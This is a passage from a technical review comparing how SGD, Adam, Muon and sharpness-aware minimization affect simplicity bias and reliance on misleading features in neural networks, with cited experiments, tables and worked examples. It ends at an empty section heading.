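On the two image sets, the differences are smaller than the variation between runs, even though Adam had more tuning. The gaps on text are large, but SGD may have trained those networks poorly. On CivilComments, its accuracy averaged over all groups was also lower, at 73.0% compared with 83.7% for Adam. SGD was run with only one learning rate, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from reliance on the simple feature.

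### Why Adam made no difference in 2020

Yunis's thesis adds a second null result to the one from 2020, because its ordinary first-round networks also used Adam. These experiments and those of Vasudeva and colleagues differ in several ways:

| Experiment with Adam | Simple feature right in training | End of training | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 2020 | 100% | 500 epochs or loss below 0.01 | AUC after shuffling | Harder features had no effect |
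| MNIST-CIFAR images, Yunis | 100% | About 2,000 epochs | Error after swapping photographs | Photographs had no effect |
| MNIST-CIFAR images, 2025 | 99% | Up to 500 epochs | Worst-group accuracy | 0.2% |
| MNIST-CIFAR images, 2025 | 95% | Up to 500 epochs | Worst-group accuracy | 14.2% |
| Colored patch, 2025 | 100% | Loss of 0.005 | Accuracy after switching colors | 86% |

The reliability of the simple feature is the best-supported explanation. When Vasudeva and colleagues made the feature more reliable by reducing the conflicting examples from 5% to 1%, Adam lost nearly all of its advantage in worst-group accuracy. Yunis's result, where the simple feature was 100% reliable, fits the same trend, although it comes from small fully connected networks. The colored patch is an exception, perhaps because even SGD made considerable use of the digits in that task.

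The random rotation in the 2020 synthetic data may also have weakened Adam's effect. It spread the linear coordinate over all 50 inputs, so the strong gradient from that coordinate could determine the sign of most updates, as in the example with two weights. In the cluster data of Vasudeva and colleagues, each feature has its own input. This explanation follows from the update rule, but nobody has tested it by training on the 2020 data with and without the rotation. It also does not explain Yunis's networks, which were trained on images without this rotation.

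Sign descent can keep strengthening a harder feature after the loss is low, so the 2020 stopping rule could have hidden a benefit of Adam. Yunis trained for much longer and found no such benefit, so early stopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The learning rate is another possible explanation, since Vasudeva and colleagues did not report a range of rates for either optimizer on the MNIST-CIFAR images.

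At 99% reliability, worst-group accuracy may be too coarse to show that the photograph affects the scores. The higher decodability in the Adam networks is consistent with such an effect. But the 2020 randomization test would have detected a strong influence on the scores, and it found none. So even allowing for the difference in measures, the 2020 result is not evidence that Adam helps when the simple feature is always right.

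### Evidence that SGD can do better

In *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Naganuma, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion after a much larger search. They trained over 20,000 networks and tested them on data that differed from the training data, such as sketches instead of photographs or objects on new backgrounds. They compared SGD and two versions of SGD with momentum against Adam and RMSProp. They also varied ε, but kept it small enough that Adam still rescaled each weight's update, because a large ε makes Adam behave like SGD with momentum.

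The best network trained with a form of SGD outperformed the best one trained with Adam or RMSProp on 10 of 12 tasks, though by less than one percentage point on four of them. In most comparisons, SGD had three versions and the Adam and RMSProp group had only two, so SGD had more chances to produce the best network. In a separate comparison of networks with equal accuracy on familiar data, SGD with momentum did better than Adam on 11 of 12 tasks.

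Their CivilComments result contradicts the later one from Vasudeva and colleagues. The best form of SGD reached 60.1% and Adam 46.8% in the earlier study, whereas the later study reports 43.7% for SGD and 69.6% for Adam. At least one of these results therefore depends on something besides the choice between SGD and Adam. The studies used different pretrained language networks and different searches.

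Unlike most of the 12 tasks, Colored MNIST isolates a simple feature that conflicts with a harder one. Naganuma and colleagues found an exception in favor of adaptive optimizers on this task. A four-layer convolutional network reached 34.0% accuracy with SGD, 73.9% with Adam and 89.3% with RMSProp. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. In their account, the adaptive optimizers fitted every training label, including the random errors, and so failed to learn the color rule.

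This exception is weak evidence that adaptive optimizers learn the digits better. In the standard version of Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are wrong, so no network can score above 75% from the digits alone. RMSProp's score above 75% must come partly from using color in reverse, which works because the test data reverse the relation between color and label. The researchers also used the test data to choose the best network, which makes such accidents more likely to appear in the results. With a ResNet-20, Adam scored 31.5%, slightly worse than SGD with momentum at 33.5%.

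Adam can also strengthen noise. *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studies images made of two patches. One patch contains a feature that occupies a single coordinate and always indicates the right label. The other contains random noise spread over many coordinates, plus a faint copy of the feature with its sign reversed.

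Suppose the feature has size 1 and the noise in each example has 100 nonzero coordinates of typical size 0.1. A step of sign descent moves each weight by η, so it can raise a unit's response to the feature by η and its response to one example's noise by about 8η. With gradient descent, the feature's weight gets a much larger total gradient, because every training example adds to it, while the noise in different examples hardly overlaps. Sign descent removes this advantage because it ignores the gradient's size.

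Zou and colleagues proved that both methods can fit such training images perfectly, but gradient descent then makes almost no test errors, while Adam does no better than guessing. Weight decay does not fix this, because it preserves whichever pattern the network learned first. In a simulation with 200 training examples, the test error was 0% for gradient descent and 88.4% for Adam. The Adam network did worse than guessing because it had learned the reversed copy of the feature. The simulation used one fixed learning rate for each method, so it illustrates the theorem but is not a tuned comparison.

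Zou and colleagues' result does not contradict the result on Gaussian clusters, because their data contain no harder feature that the network could learn instead. Both theories describe Adam's tendency to amplify weak gradients, which helps when the weak gradient comes from a harder feature and hurts when it comes from noise. On data with conflicting examples, this tendency could help or hurt.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) challenge the claim that Adam is generally better at avoiding misleading features. They added a single bright pixel to each MNIST training image, at a location that identified the digit, so the pixel and the handwriting each fully predicted the label. They then trained a small convolutional network for 10 epochs, choosing the learning rate separately for each optimizer. On test images without the pixel, the network reached a higher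 peak accuracy with SGD than with Adam.

They attribute this to the strength of each feature's gradient. SGD learns the feature with the stronger gradient first, and one pixel produces a weaker gradient than a whole digit, even though the pixel is much simpler. Adam learns both at about the same time, so it starts using the pixel earlier. After 100 epochs, the SGD network still followed the digit more often than the pixel when the two disagreed.

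Adam can outperform SGD when the pixel is brighter. Dragutinović and colleagues left the pixel out of 5% or 10% of the training images and varied its brightness in the rest. They tested the networks on images where the pixel pointed to the wrong digit. SGD did better with a faint pixel, but increasing the brightness reduced its accuracy more than Adam's. These scores are each optimizer's best accuracy during training, which may be higher than its final accuracy. If brightness explains the reversal, Adam should also do better on the MNIST-CIFAR images, where the digit is both simple and high in contrast.

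## Muon and other optimizers that equalize update directions

Adam equalizes step sizes across individual weights, so its effect depends on how the inputs encode each feature. Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once and equalizes the size of its update across directions. It became popular because it trains language models quickly, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used it for its V4 model.

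Evidence on whether Muon reduces simplicity bias is mixed. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2025) found that networks trained with Muon rely less on misleading features than networks trained with SGD. Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite on some data. Much of the conflict arises because "simple" can mean either that a feature dominates the data or that it needs only a simple decision boundary.

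### Setting the strengths equal

The gradient G of one weight matrix has a row for each unit and a column for each input. The singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions:

G = s₁·u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂·u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern across the inputs, each u is a pattern across the units, and the number s is the strength of that pair. SGD subtracts η·G, where η is the learning rate, so it moves furthest along the strongest direction. Muon replaces every nonzero strength with 1:

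W ← W − η·(u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …).

In practice, Muon decomposes a running average of gradients. It approximates the result with matrix multiplications, because an exact decomposition at every step would take too long. Theorists usually study a simpler rule, spectral gradient descent, which decomposes the current gradient exactly. Shampoo, an older optimizer, rescales the gradient using matrices that summarize past gradients. Shampoo is equivalent to spectral gradient descent when those matrices use only the current gradient.

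When a 2 × 2 gradient matrix has 10 and 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, SGD with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the two diagonal weights by 0.1 and 0.001. Spectral gradient descent with the same learning rate changes both by 0.01. In this example, sign descent, the idealized form of Adam, takes the same step.

The two rules differ once a rotation mixes the weights. Rotating both the inputs and the outputs by 45 degrees gives a matrix with rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05), whose strengths are still 10 and 0.1. All four entries are positive, so sign descent changes them equally and doesn't move the weaker direction in that step. Spectral gradient descent still moves both directions by 0.01.

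Li, Di and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Muon Learns Facts Better*. In a simplified language model, rotating the word vectors does not change the course of learning under idealized Muon but can change it under sign descent. The random rotation in the 2020 synthetic data should therefore not weaken Muon, although it may have weakened Adam.

### Learning in sequence or in parallel

A two-layer linear network shows how equal steps affect a whole training run. Suppose it is learning a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix with strengths of 10 and 0.1, and the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let s be the target strength of one direction and σ the strength learned so far. Each layer contributes a factor a = √σ, and with squared error, each layer's gradient along that direction has strength a·(s − σ).

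Gradient descent with small steps moves a at that rate, which gives

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

If both directions start at σ = 0.0001, the stronger one is half learned at t = 0.58 and the weaker one at t = 34.5. At t = 0.58, the weaker one has risen only from 0.10% to 0.11% of its target. The network learns them in sequence because each direction grows in proportion to its own target and current size.

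Spectral gradient descent increases a at a constant rate of 1 until σ reaches s. Both directions therefore follow the same curve, roughly σ = t². The weaker direction reaches its target at about t = 0.3, when the stronger one is at 1% of its target. The stronger direction reaches its target at about t = 3.2.

The two directions in this example differ in strength but need equally simple boundaries. Strong features often also need simple boundaries. Vasudeva and colleagues found that color accounts for the strongest directions in Colored MNIST images, while the digit's shape appears in weaker ones. But a weak feature can also be simple to use, like the faint pixel that Dragutinović and colleagues added to digit images.

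### Rare classes and misleading features

The theory of Vasudeva and colleagues covers a linear model trained on data in which some classes are rarer than others. Each class forms a cluster in its own direction, and rarer classes have weaker directions. In one example, three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data. Their formulas imply that gradient descent has half learned the three directions at t = 1.1, 1.6 and 2.1, respectively. Spectral gradient descent strengthens all three at the same rate and finishes learning them between t = 0.62 and 0.80, the rarest first.

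One theorem shows that, if the rarest class is rare enough and there are enough classes, spectral gradient descent's advantage over gradient descent on that class grows at least linearly with time until spectral gradient descent has fitted the class. Normalizing the overall size of the gradient descent steps doesn't remove the advantage. However, both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the advantage lasts only if training stops early. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Muon would prevent permanent neglect of the harder feature.

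Their experiment on MNIST-CIFAR images addresses that question more directly. The digit matched the label 95% of the time and the photograph always did. They trained a ResNet-34 until the loss fell to 0.01, up to a maximum of 500 epochs, and chose each optimizer's settings by worst-group accuracy on separate data. Throughout training, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD, and also higher accuracy after they retrained the last layer on balanced data. Adam improved more slowly than Muon but reached a similar level. The paper reports these results as curves averaged over three runs.

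The large batches of 2,048 may have put SGD at a disadvantage. The highest learning rate for SGD was 0.1, a hundred times the rate in *The Rich and the Simple*, but the batches were 64 times larger. The ratio of learning rate to batch size was therefore only about 1.6 times higher. Vasudeva and colleagues chose large batches because earlier work had found that they produce the widest gap between SGD and Adam.

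Muon's advantage over Adam was less consistent than its advantage over SGD:

| Task | Muon compared with Adam |
|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR images | Better early, similar at the end |
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes, random starting weights | Better on rare classes, mostly early |
| CIFAR-10 with rare classes, pretrained network | Worse on rare classes |
| CelebA portraits, pretrained network | Similar after enough epochs |
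| MultiNLI sentence pairs, pretrained network | Worse in the worst group |
| Short stories, common and rare words | Faster on both |
| Short stories mixed with arithmetic | Similar |

Giving rare groups more weight in the loss had a stronger effect than Muon on Colored MNIST. With this weighting, a normalized form of SGD with momentum did better than Muon very early in training. Muon's practical advantage is that it doesn't require knowing which examples belong to which group.

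### Where learning strong directions first helps

Dragutinović and colleagues also tested Muon on their digit images with an added pixel, using batches of 64. Like Adam, Muon made the network start using the pixel earlier than SGD did. At the end of training, when the pixel and the handwriting disagreed, the Muon network's predictions matched the pixel more often than the handwriting, unlike the SGD network's.

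The two networks differed in how much they relied on each feature, even though probes could decode both features perfectly from the last hidden layer of either network. There was no untrained network for comparison. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD. Brightening the pixel makes it a stronger feature without changing how simple its boundary is, so the pixel's strength explains this reversal better than the simplicity of its boundary.

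Learning in parallel can also prevent a network from finding a rule that several tasks share. In one experiment, a linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code, and sent the answer to one of seven outputs. The correct answer depended only on the number, but training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also answered correctly on the other 35, but the one trained with spectral gradient descent generally did not.

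Under gradient descent, a shared representation grows faster than one specific to a single combination because it receives gradients from every combination, while the specific one receives them only from its own. Making the update directions equally strong removes this advantage.

Dragutinović and colleagues extended the theory to linear attention, a simplified version of the mechanism that transformers use to combine information from different positions in a sequence. They proved that, from small and suitably aligned starting weights, gradient descent learns attention's parallel parts, called heads, one at a time, while spectral gradient descent learns them all together. If the inputs have twice as much variance along one direction as along another, gradient descent learns the head for the higher-variance direction in about a quarter of the time it takes to learn the other head. With spectral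 gradient descent and long input sequences, learning the first head takes about 79% as long as learning the second.

They then trained a small transformer to continue sequences that move around a circle of eight numbers in equal steps. The training sequences moved forward by 1, 2 or 3, or backward by 1 or 3. The network trained with SGD also learned to move backward by 2, which it had never seen, but the networks trained with Muon or Adam did not.

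SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced squared error with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. It also disappeared when they added layer normalization or the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain. The experiment shows that equal steps can interfere with learning a shared rule, but it provides little evidence about how often this happens in full-sized transformers.

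### A task that requires both features

Li and colleagues studied a task where parallel learning helps. Their model has to recall facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an answer. For example, it should produce "Paris" from "France" and "capital". The subject and relation appear among irrelevant words. All subject-relation pairs are equally common, so with 64 subjects and 16 relations, each subject appears a quarter as often as each relation.

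Under gradient descent, the model learned the information from the relation first. It took about twice as long to reach the same accuracy on the information from the subject, in line with a prediction that the ratio of the two times grows like √(S/R) for S subjects and R relations. Under idealized Muon, the two times were nearly equal.

Muon also avoids much of the slowdown that occurs as example weights fade, because its steps stay the same size when the gradient shrinks. Li and colleagues proved that the error remaining after training time T falls slightly faster than 1/T under gradient descent, but exponentially in a power of T under idealized Muon.

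The model needs both the subject and the relation to identify the answer, so a model trained with gradient descent also has to learn both eventually. Learning them in parallel saves time without changing which features the finished model needs. But in the pixel experiment, either feature was enough on its own, and parallel learning made the network rely more on the one that would later mislead it.

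### How batch size changes the order

These theories assume that every step uses the exact gradient. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) shows that noise from small batches can restore the sequential learning that Muon otherwise removes. In the paper's model, the step along a direction depends on the sign of the sum of the gradient and random noise. If the gradient is small compared with the noise, this sign is wrong almost half the time, and most of the steps cancel out.

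For normally distributed noise, the average step follows from the probability of getting the right sign. With gradient strengths of 10 and 0.1, it is:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Average step, strength 10 | Average step, strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.004 |

With enough noise, the average step is nearly proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. Jacobs and Burkholz proved that a two-layer linear network then follows dσ/dt = √σ·(s − σ), apart from a rescaling of time shared by all directions. In the earlier example, the weaker direction would have reached 1.4% of its target when the stronger one was half learned, compared with 0.11% under gradient descent and 100% under spectral gradient descent without noise.

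The order returns, but without the long delays, because both directions begin to grow at once. More layers make the separation sharper. The proof also assumes that the noise is independent of direction and shrinks with the loss, whereas noise from real batches is concentrated in a few directions.

To test the theory, Jacobs and Burkholz trained a two-layer linear network to reconstruct a 10 × 10 matrix with five nonzero strengths from 2,000 examples. Spectral gradient descent learned the five directions in parallel when each batch contained all 2,000 examples, but in sequence, strongest first, when each batch contained only one. They plot this separation but don't quantify it. The contrast remained when they added momentum, and changing the learning rate had little effect on the small-batch result.

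Batch size can also change the final solution. In another experiment, a linear network with 20 layers had to recover five nonzero numbers out of 100 from 40 examples. The network reduced to separate coordinates, which makes spectral gradient descent and sign descent the same rule. It found the correct five coordinates when trained on one example per batch, but with the full batch it fitted the training data using many wrong ones.

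The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Jacobs and Burkholz measured effective rank, which counts the directions in a weight matrix, with weak directions counting for less, but doesn't show which features a network uses. In an image transformer, the effective rank of the matrix that controls attention rose by about 42% as the batch size grew from 256 to 6,144. In a language model with 162 million weights, the total effective rank rose by only 0.6% as the batch size grew from 256 to 1,024, or by 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch size. The language model took fewer steps with larger batches, which might explain part of the change.

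A small batch does not always restore the order strongly enough to matter. In the experiment with seven sources, spectral gradient descent failed to find the shared rule even with batches of only 14 examples. In the pixel experiment, Muon and SGD still differed clearly with batches of 64. In the theory, the effect depends on the size of the noise relative to the gradient, so the batch size at which the order returns should vary from task to task.

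Smaller batches could therefore have opposite effects under SGD and Muon. They reduced reliance on color in the learning-rate experiments, which used SGD, but under Muon they could increase reliance on a dominant simple feature by again letting the network learn it before other features. Nobody has tested this by repeating Vasudeva and colleagues' MNIST-CIFAR comparison with smaller batches.

### Muon when the simple feature is always right

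Muon did not make the small, fully connected networks use the photographs in Yunis's swapping test on the original MNIST-CIFAR images. The result might differ for a convolutional network. Vasudeva and colleagues used a convolutional network in their comparison, but they included conflicting examples and measured worst-group accuracy instead of shuffling or swapping the features.

The pixel experiment measured feature reliance when the simple feature was fully predictive, but the network trained with SGD already used the handwriting, so Muon had no complete neglect to correct.

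None of the four papers on Muon appears to test slab features, and their theories don't establish whether Muon would help a network learn them. As in the 2020 theorem, a slab gives each hidden unit only a weak push early in training. Muon could enlarge these pushes enough for the network to learn the slab. But it would also enlarge equally weak pushes from chance patterns in the training examples, which could help the network memorize the data without learning the slab.

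## Sharpness-aware minimization

Adam and Muon start from the same gradient as SGD and rescale it. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) computes the gradient at a different point. If g is the gradient at the current weights w, ‖g‖ its length and η the learning rate, one step is

w̃ = w + ρ·g/‖g‖

w ← w − η·(gradient at w̃).

The first line moves the weights a fixed distance ρ, the perturbation radius, in the direction that raises the loss. With g = (3, 4) and ρ = 0.1, this move is (0.06, 0.08). Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps the move the same length even when the gradient is almost zero. The second line updates the original weights using the gradient at the shifted point. SAM needs two gradients per step, which roughly doubles the training time. With ρ = 0, it is ordinary SGD.

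Foret and colleagues proposed SAM in 2020 to find flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, because they expected networks at such minima to do better on new data. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, argue that SAM overcomes simplicity bias. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, conclude instead that SAM intensifies the bias.

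### Probing networks trained with SAM

Springer and colleagues trained networks with SGD and SAM on four image data sets, each with two labelled features. They then probed each network's last hidden layer for one feature at a time, using a set of images in which every combination of the two features appeared equally often.

The table gives error rates in percent, with the standard deviation over four runs. Each FMNIST-MNIST image joins a digit to a small grey picture of a piece of clothing.

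| Data | Method | Test error | Probe error, easier feature | Probe error, harder feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | SGD | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 0.1 ± 0.02 | 12.7 ± 1.05 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | SAM | 0.0 ± 0.01 | 0.1 ± 0.03 | 10.2 ± 0.51 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | SGD | 0.5 ± 0.52 | 5.8 ± 4.15 | 11.6 ± 1.93 |
| FMNIST-MNIST | SAM | 0.0 ± 0.02 | 0.3 ± 0.10 | 10.5 ± 0.36 |
| CelebA | SGD | 4.7 ± 0.07 | 10.9 ± 1.15 | 20.9 ± 0.93 |
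| CelebA | SAM | 4.3 ± 0.10 | 8.7 ± 0.51 | 15.1 ± 1.10 |
| Waterbirds | SGD | 5.2 ± 0.13 | 11.7 ± 2.28 | 21.8 ± 0.99 |
| Waterbirds | SAM | 4.6 ± 0.12 | 7.8 ± 0.50 | 19.7 ± 2.00 |

SAM lowered the average probe error for the harder feature on all four data sets. The improvement is clear on CelebA and the MNIST-CIFAR images, but the spreads overlap on Waterbirds and FMNIST-MNIST.

Springer and colleagues call a feature "hard" if the probe makes more errors on it after SGD training. By that rule, the harder feature is gender on CelebA and the background on Waterbirds, although the networks were learning to predict hair color and bird type. On these two data sets, the figures for the harder feature therefore show that SAM made the misleading feature easier to decode. Probe error also fell on the easier feature, which is the one engineers want the network to use.

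The MNIST-CIFAR images are the closest match to the 2020 experiments. The digit always matches the label, and the photograph shows an airplane or a car. The networks started from random weights and trained for 20 epochs without data augmentation or weight decay. Springer and colleagues tried three learning rates for both methods and, for SAM, six radii from 0.01 to 0.2. They chose the settings by validation accuracy, which hardly differs between settings when a network can classify almost every image from the digit alone. The main text describes the network as fully connected but the appendix as convolutional, and the two kinds differ greatly in how well they handle photographs.

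A probe could already identify the photograph with 87.3% accuracy after SGD training, and SAM raised this to 89.8%. The table includes no untrained network, so it is unclear how much of either figure comes from training. As Springer and colleagues acknowledge, the probes also measure only whether a feature can be decoded, not whether the network relies on it. The limited evidence on reliance comes from data with conflicting examples and is discouraging. Of all the training settings Barsbey and colleagues tried, an adaptive version of SAM had the lowest accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR images.

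### Two effects of the uphill move

To find out why SAM helps, Springer and colleagues built a small task in which the harder feature is easy to isolate. Each input has four coordinates. Two of them place the example on a line, with one class on each side of the center, and the other two place it on one of two interlocking spirals. Both features fully predict the label. The network processes them separately and combines the results only in its last layer, so the score is

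a·s + b·h,

where s is the output for the simple feature, h is the output for the harder one, and a and b are the last-layer weights. They also simplified SAM so that the uphill move changes only a and b. The downhill step still updates every weight.

The gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights in the earlier layers is

−y · λ · (a·∇s + b·∇h).

Here λ is the example weight, which shrinks as the example's margin grows, and ∇s and ∇h are the gradients of the two outputs. The last-layer weights determine the margin, and therefore λ, and also act as separate step sizes for learning the two features.

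Suppose a = 3 and b = 0.5, the simple output s equals the label, and h is still zero for every example because the network has learned nothing about the harder feature. Changing b then has no effect on the loss, so SAM raises the loss by reducing a. With a radius of 1, it computes the gradient at a = 2 and b = 0.5.

| | SGD | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weight of the simple feature | 3 | 2 |
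| Last-layer weight of the harder feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Example weight | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Push toward learning the simple feature (λ·a) | 0.142 | 0.238 |
| Push toward learning the harder feature (λ·b) | 0.024 | 0.060 |

The push toward the harder feature becomes 2.5 times as strong, while the push toward the simple one becomes 1.7 times as strong. Most of the gain comes from the larger example weight. The ratio between the two pushes falls from 6 to 4 because the simple feature's last-layer weight is smaller, while the harder feature's is unchanged in this example.

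The uphill move also makes the example weights more even. If the simple output is 0.5 for one example and 1.5 for another, both with the correct sign, the first has about 17 times the weight of the second under SGD, but only about 6 times under SAM. More examples therefore contribute to learning the harder feature.

Once the harder output h is no longer zero, SAM's uphill step can raise its last-layer weight, b, too. Suppose h is +1 or −1 and matches the label only half the time. Examples where h is wrong have smaller margins and therefore larger weights in the gradient, so increasing b raises the loss. The uphill step changes the last-layer weights to about 2.1 for the simple feature and 0.9 for the harder one. This increases the weight of an example where h is wrong from 0.076 to 0.235, and that of an example where h is right from 0.029 to 0.048. Most of the added weight goes to examples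 that the simple feature classifies correctly and the harder one does not.

Springer and colleagues observed these effects in the spiral task. The harder output was least accurate with SGD and improved as they increased the radius. They then tested whether the two effects cause the improvement. They trained with ordinary SGD but replaced the ratio b/a by a fixed value in one part of the gradient at a time:

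- Changing the ratio only inside the example weight lowered the error on the spiral.
- Changing it only in the step sizes for the two features lowered the error by a comparable amount.
- Changing it in both places matched the simplified SAM.

The evidence for larger networks is incomplete. On CelebA and Waterbirds, the uphill move made the example weights more even and gave more weight to examples on which a probe for the harder feature did badly. Researchers cannot directly check the effect on step sizes, because the two features share parameters throughout an ordinary network.

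Neither effect requires conflicting examples, whereas the proposed mechanism for large learning rates depends on confident errors on those examples. SAM could therefore help a network learn the photographs even when the digit always indicates the correct label.

The larger example weights may not help for long, though. In the single-weight model of long training, the margin z under SAM follows

dz/dt = 1/(1 + e^(z − ρ)),

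so z approaches log t + ρ instead of log t. The total signal by time t is thus larger by ρ and no more, however long training lasts. With a radius of 1 at t = 9,900, it rises from 9.2 to 10.2. In a deeper network the gain can be greater. Springer and colleagues estimate that SAM multiplies an example's weight by roughly e^(ρ·n), where n is the length of the score's gradient with respect to the weights that SAM moves. That length tends to grow as the network's weights grow.

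### Proofs that SAM learns features more evenly

*Changing the Training Data Distribution to Reduce Simplicity Bias Improves In-distribution Generalization* (Nguyen, Haddad et al., 2024) analyzes SAM without restricting it to the last layer. The model is a two-layer convolutional network with a cubic activation, and its input images consist of patches. In each image, one patch contains a slow feature, another may contain a stronger, fast feature, and the rest are noise.

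Early in training, a filter's response to a feature grows in proportion to the share of images that contain the feature, the cube of the feature's strength and the square of the response so far. The cube gives stronger features a large head start. Suppose the fast feature has strength 2 and is in 90% of images, while the slow one has strength 1 and is in all of them. If the two responses start out equal, the response to the fast feature initially grows 7.2 times as quickly. By the time it surges, the response to the slow feature has risen by only about 16%.

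SAM's uphill move is mostly along the fast feature, because that feature dominates the gradient. With both responses at 0.1 and a radius of 0.01, the move slows the fast feature's growth by about 19% and the slow feature's by about 3%. This lowers the ratio of the fast feature's growth rate to the slow feature's from 7.2 to 6.0.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, from the same starting point and with a small radius, the gap between the two responses is smaller under SAM than under gradient descent at every step early in training. This alone is weak evidence that SAM learns the features more evenly, because an optimizer that learned everything more slowly would also have a smaller gap at the same step. They also proved that the slow feature makes up a larger share of SAM's gradient than of gradient descent's when both gradients are scaled to the same length, which rules out slower learning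 as the whole explanation.

Even so, both methods learn only the fast feature at first. When SAM has learned it, the response to the slow feature is still about as small as at the start. Nguyen and colleagues also say that SAM learns the same set of features as SGD, but at a more even speed. This is a weaker claim than saying that SAM learns features SGD would never use. Their two features differ in strength and frequency but need equally complex boundaries.

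They also proved that strengthening the slow feature by the right factor gives gradient descent the same normalized gradient as SAM. In the example above, a factor of about 1.06 is enough. This led them to a method that changes the data instead of the optimizer:

1. Train the network for a few epochs.
2. Divide the images of each class into two clusters according to the network's outputs.
3. Duplicate every image in the cluster with the higher average loss.
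4. Restart from the original weights and train on the enlarged data set.

Nguyen and colleagues report that this improved test accuracy on several standard image collections with both SGD and SAM, and that it also worked with data augmentation. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, so these results don't measure reliance on a misleading feature.

The method needs some images in which the fast feature is missing or weak. Every MNIST-CIFAR image contains the correct digit, so the high-loss cluster would probably contain images with badly written digits. Duplicating those images would not make the photographs more useful for reducing the loss.

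Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, extend the theory to linear attention. Their model receives a sequence of example inputs and answers, which follow a linear rule, and has to predict the answer to a new input. The features are directions in which the inputs vary, each with a variance λ. The attention heads learn them one at a time, starting with the largest variance. While a head is learning a feature, its weight v follows

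gradient descent: dv/dt = λ²·v²

SAM: dv/dt = λ²·v·(v − 2ρ/√3),

apart from a constant that scales time. SAM slows the learning of every feature. The radius must also be small enough that v starts above 2ρ/√3, or v would shrink.

Gangavarapu and colleagues proved that SAM distributes learning times more evenly across features, as measured by the entropy of the features' shares of the total time. But the equations imply that the change can be very small. One example has two features with variances of 1 and 0.5, a starting weight of 0.1 and a radius of 0.05, where a feature counts as learned when its weight reaches λ^(−1/3), about its final value.

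| | Time for the first feature | Time for the second feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 9.0 | 36.8 | 4.09 |
| SAM | 13.9 | 56.4 | 4.06 |

The factor λ² multiplies the whole right-hand side of both equations, so no radius can bring the ratio below 4. The theorem shows the direction of the effect but gives little reason to expect the effect to be large. In the paper's simulations of the attention model, the drops in the loss that mark each newly learned feature are visibly more even under SAM, so the approximation may leave out part of the effect.

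SAM was too slow for the researchers' tests on language models. On Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, a variant of SAM took about six times as long as AdamW, a version of Adam with a modified weight decay. The researchers changed the training data instead, using a method like the one for images. They briefly trained a model with 70 million weights on 262,000 mathematics problems and tracked its loss on each one. They marked about 38% of the problems as hard and duplicated these before training four larger models. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 18% in relative terms, with gains under both AdamW and Muon. In another test, adding synthetic rewrites of the hard problems helped less than duplicating them, and doing both helped most. Duplicating random problems made no difference and duplicating easy ones lowered accuracy, so the gains came from the choice of problems and not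 from the extra training. However, test accuracy does not measure which features the models used.

### A preference that can reverse during training

In *Minor First, Major Last*, Moon, Si and Yun (2026) found that SAM can favor weak features early in training and strong ones later. They studied networks in which each input coordinate has its own weight in every layer, and the product of those weights is the coordinate's coefficient β in the score. With one layer, SAM eventually reaches the same direction as gradient descent, but with two layers the methods behave differently.

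In their simplest case the training set is a single example with positive coordinates μ₁, μ₂ and so on. Under gradient descent, each coefficient grows at a proportional rate of 2μ, so the largest coordinate always grows fastest. Under SAM the rate is

2μ·(1 − ρμ/n),

where n measures the size of the gradient and grows as the network learns. The subtracted term slows large coordinates most. For coordinates of 1 and 2 and a radius of 1, the rates are:

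| Size of the gradient, n | Rate for coordinate 1 | Rate for coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

These rates leave out a time-dependent factor that is the same for both coordinates. The network at first strengthens the smaller coordinate more, then switches to the larger one. How long the first phase lasts depends on the starting weights. If they are large, the network strengthens the larger coordinate more from the beginning. If they are too small, all the coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. For starting weights in between, the bounds Moon and colleagues derive imply that a weaker coordinate's coefficient can temporarily be more than ten times that of the strongest.

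They also proved that if the loss goes to zero and the coefficients settle on a direction, that direction is the same as under gradient descent. In this model, SAM's bias toward weak features is therefore temporary, and how SAM compares with SGD depends on when training stops. Springer and colleagues trained their MNIST-CIFAR networks for only 20 epochs.

A small coordinate is weak, but a single threshold separates the classes on it just as it does on a large one. A small coordinate may also be irrelevant to the task. When Moon and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, maps of the pixels that influenced its output emphasized faint background regions more under SAM than under gradient descent, which is no improvement if the network should use the digit.

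### Low-rank, flat and shared solutions

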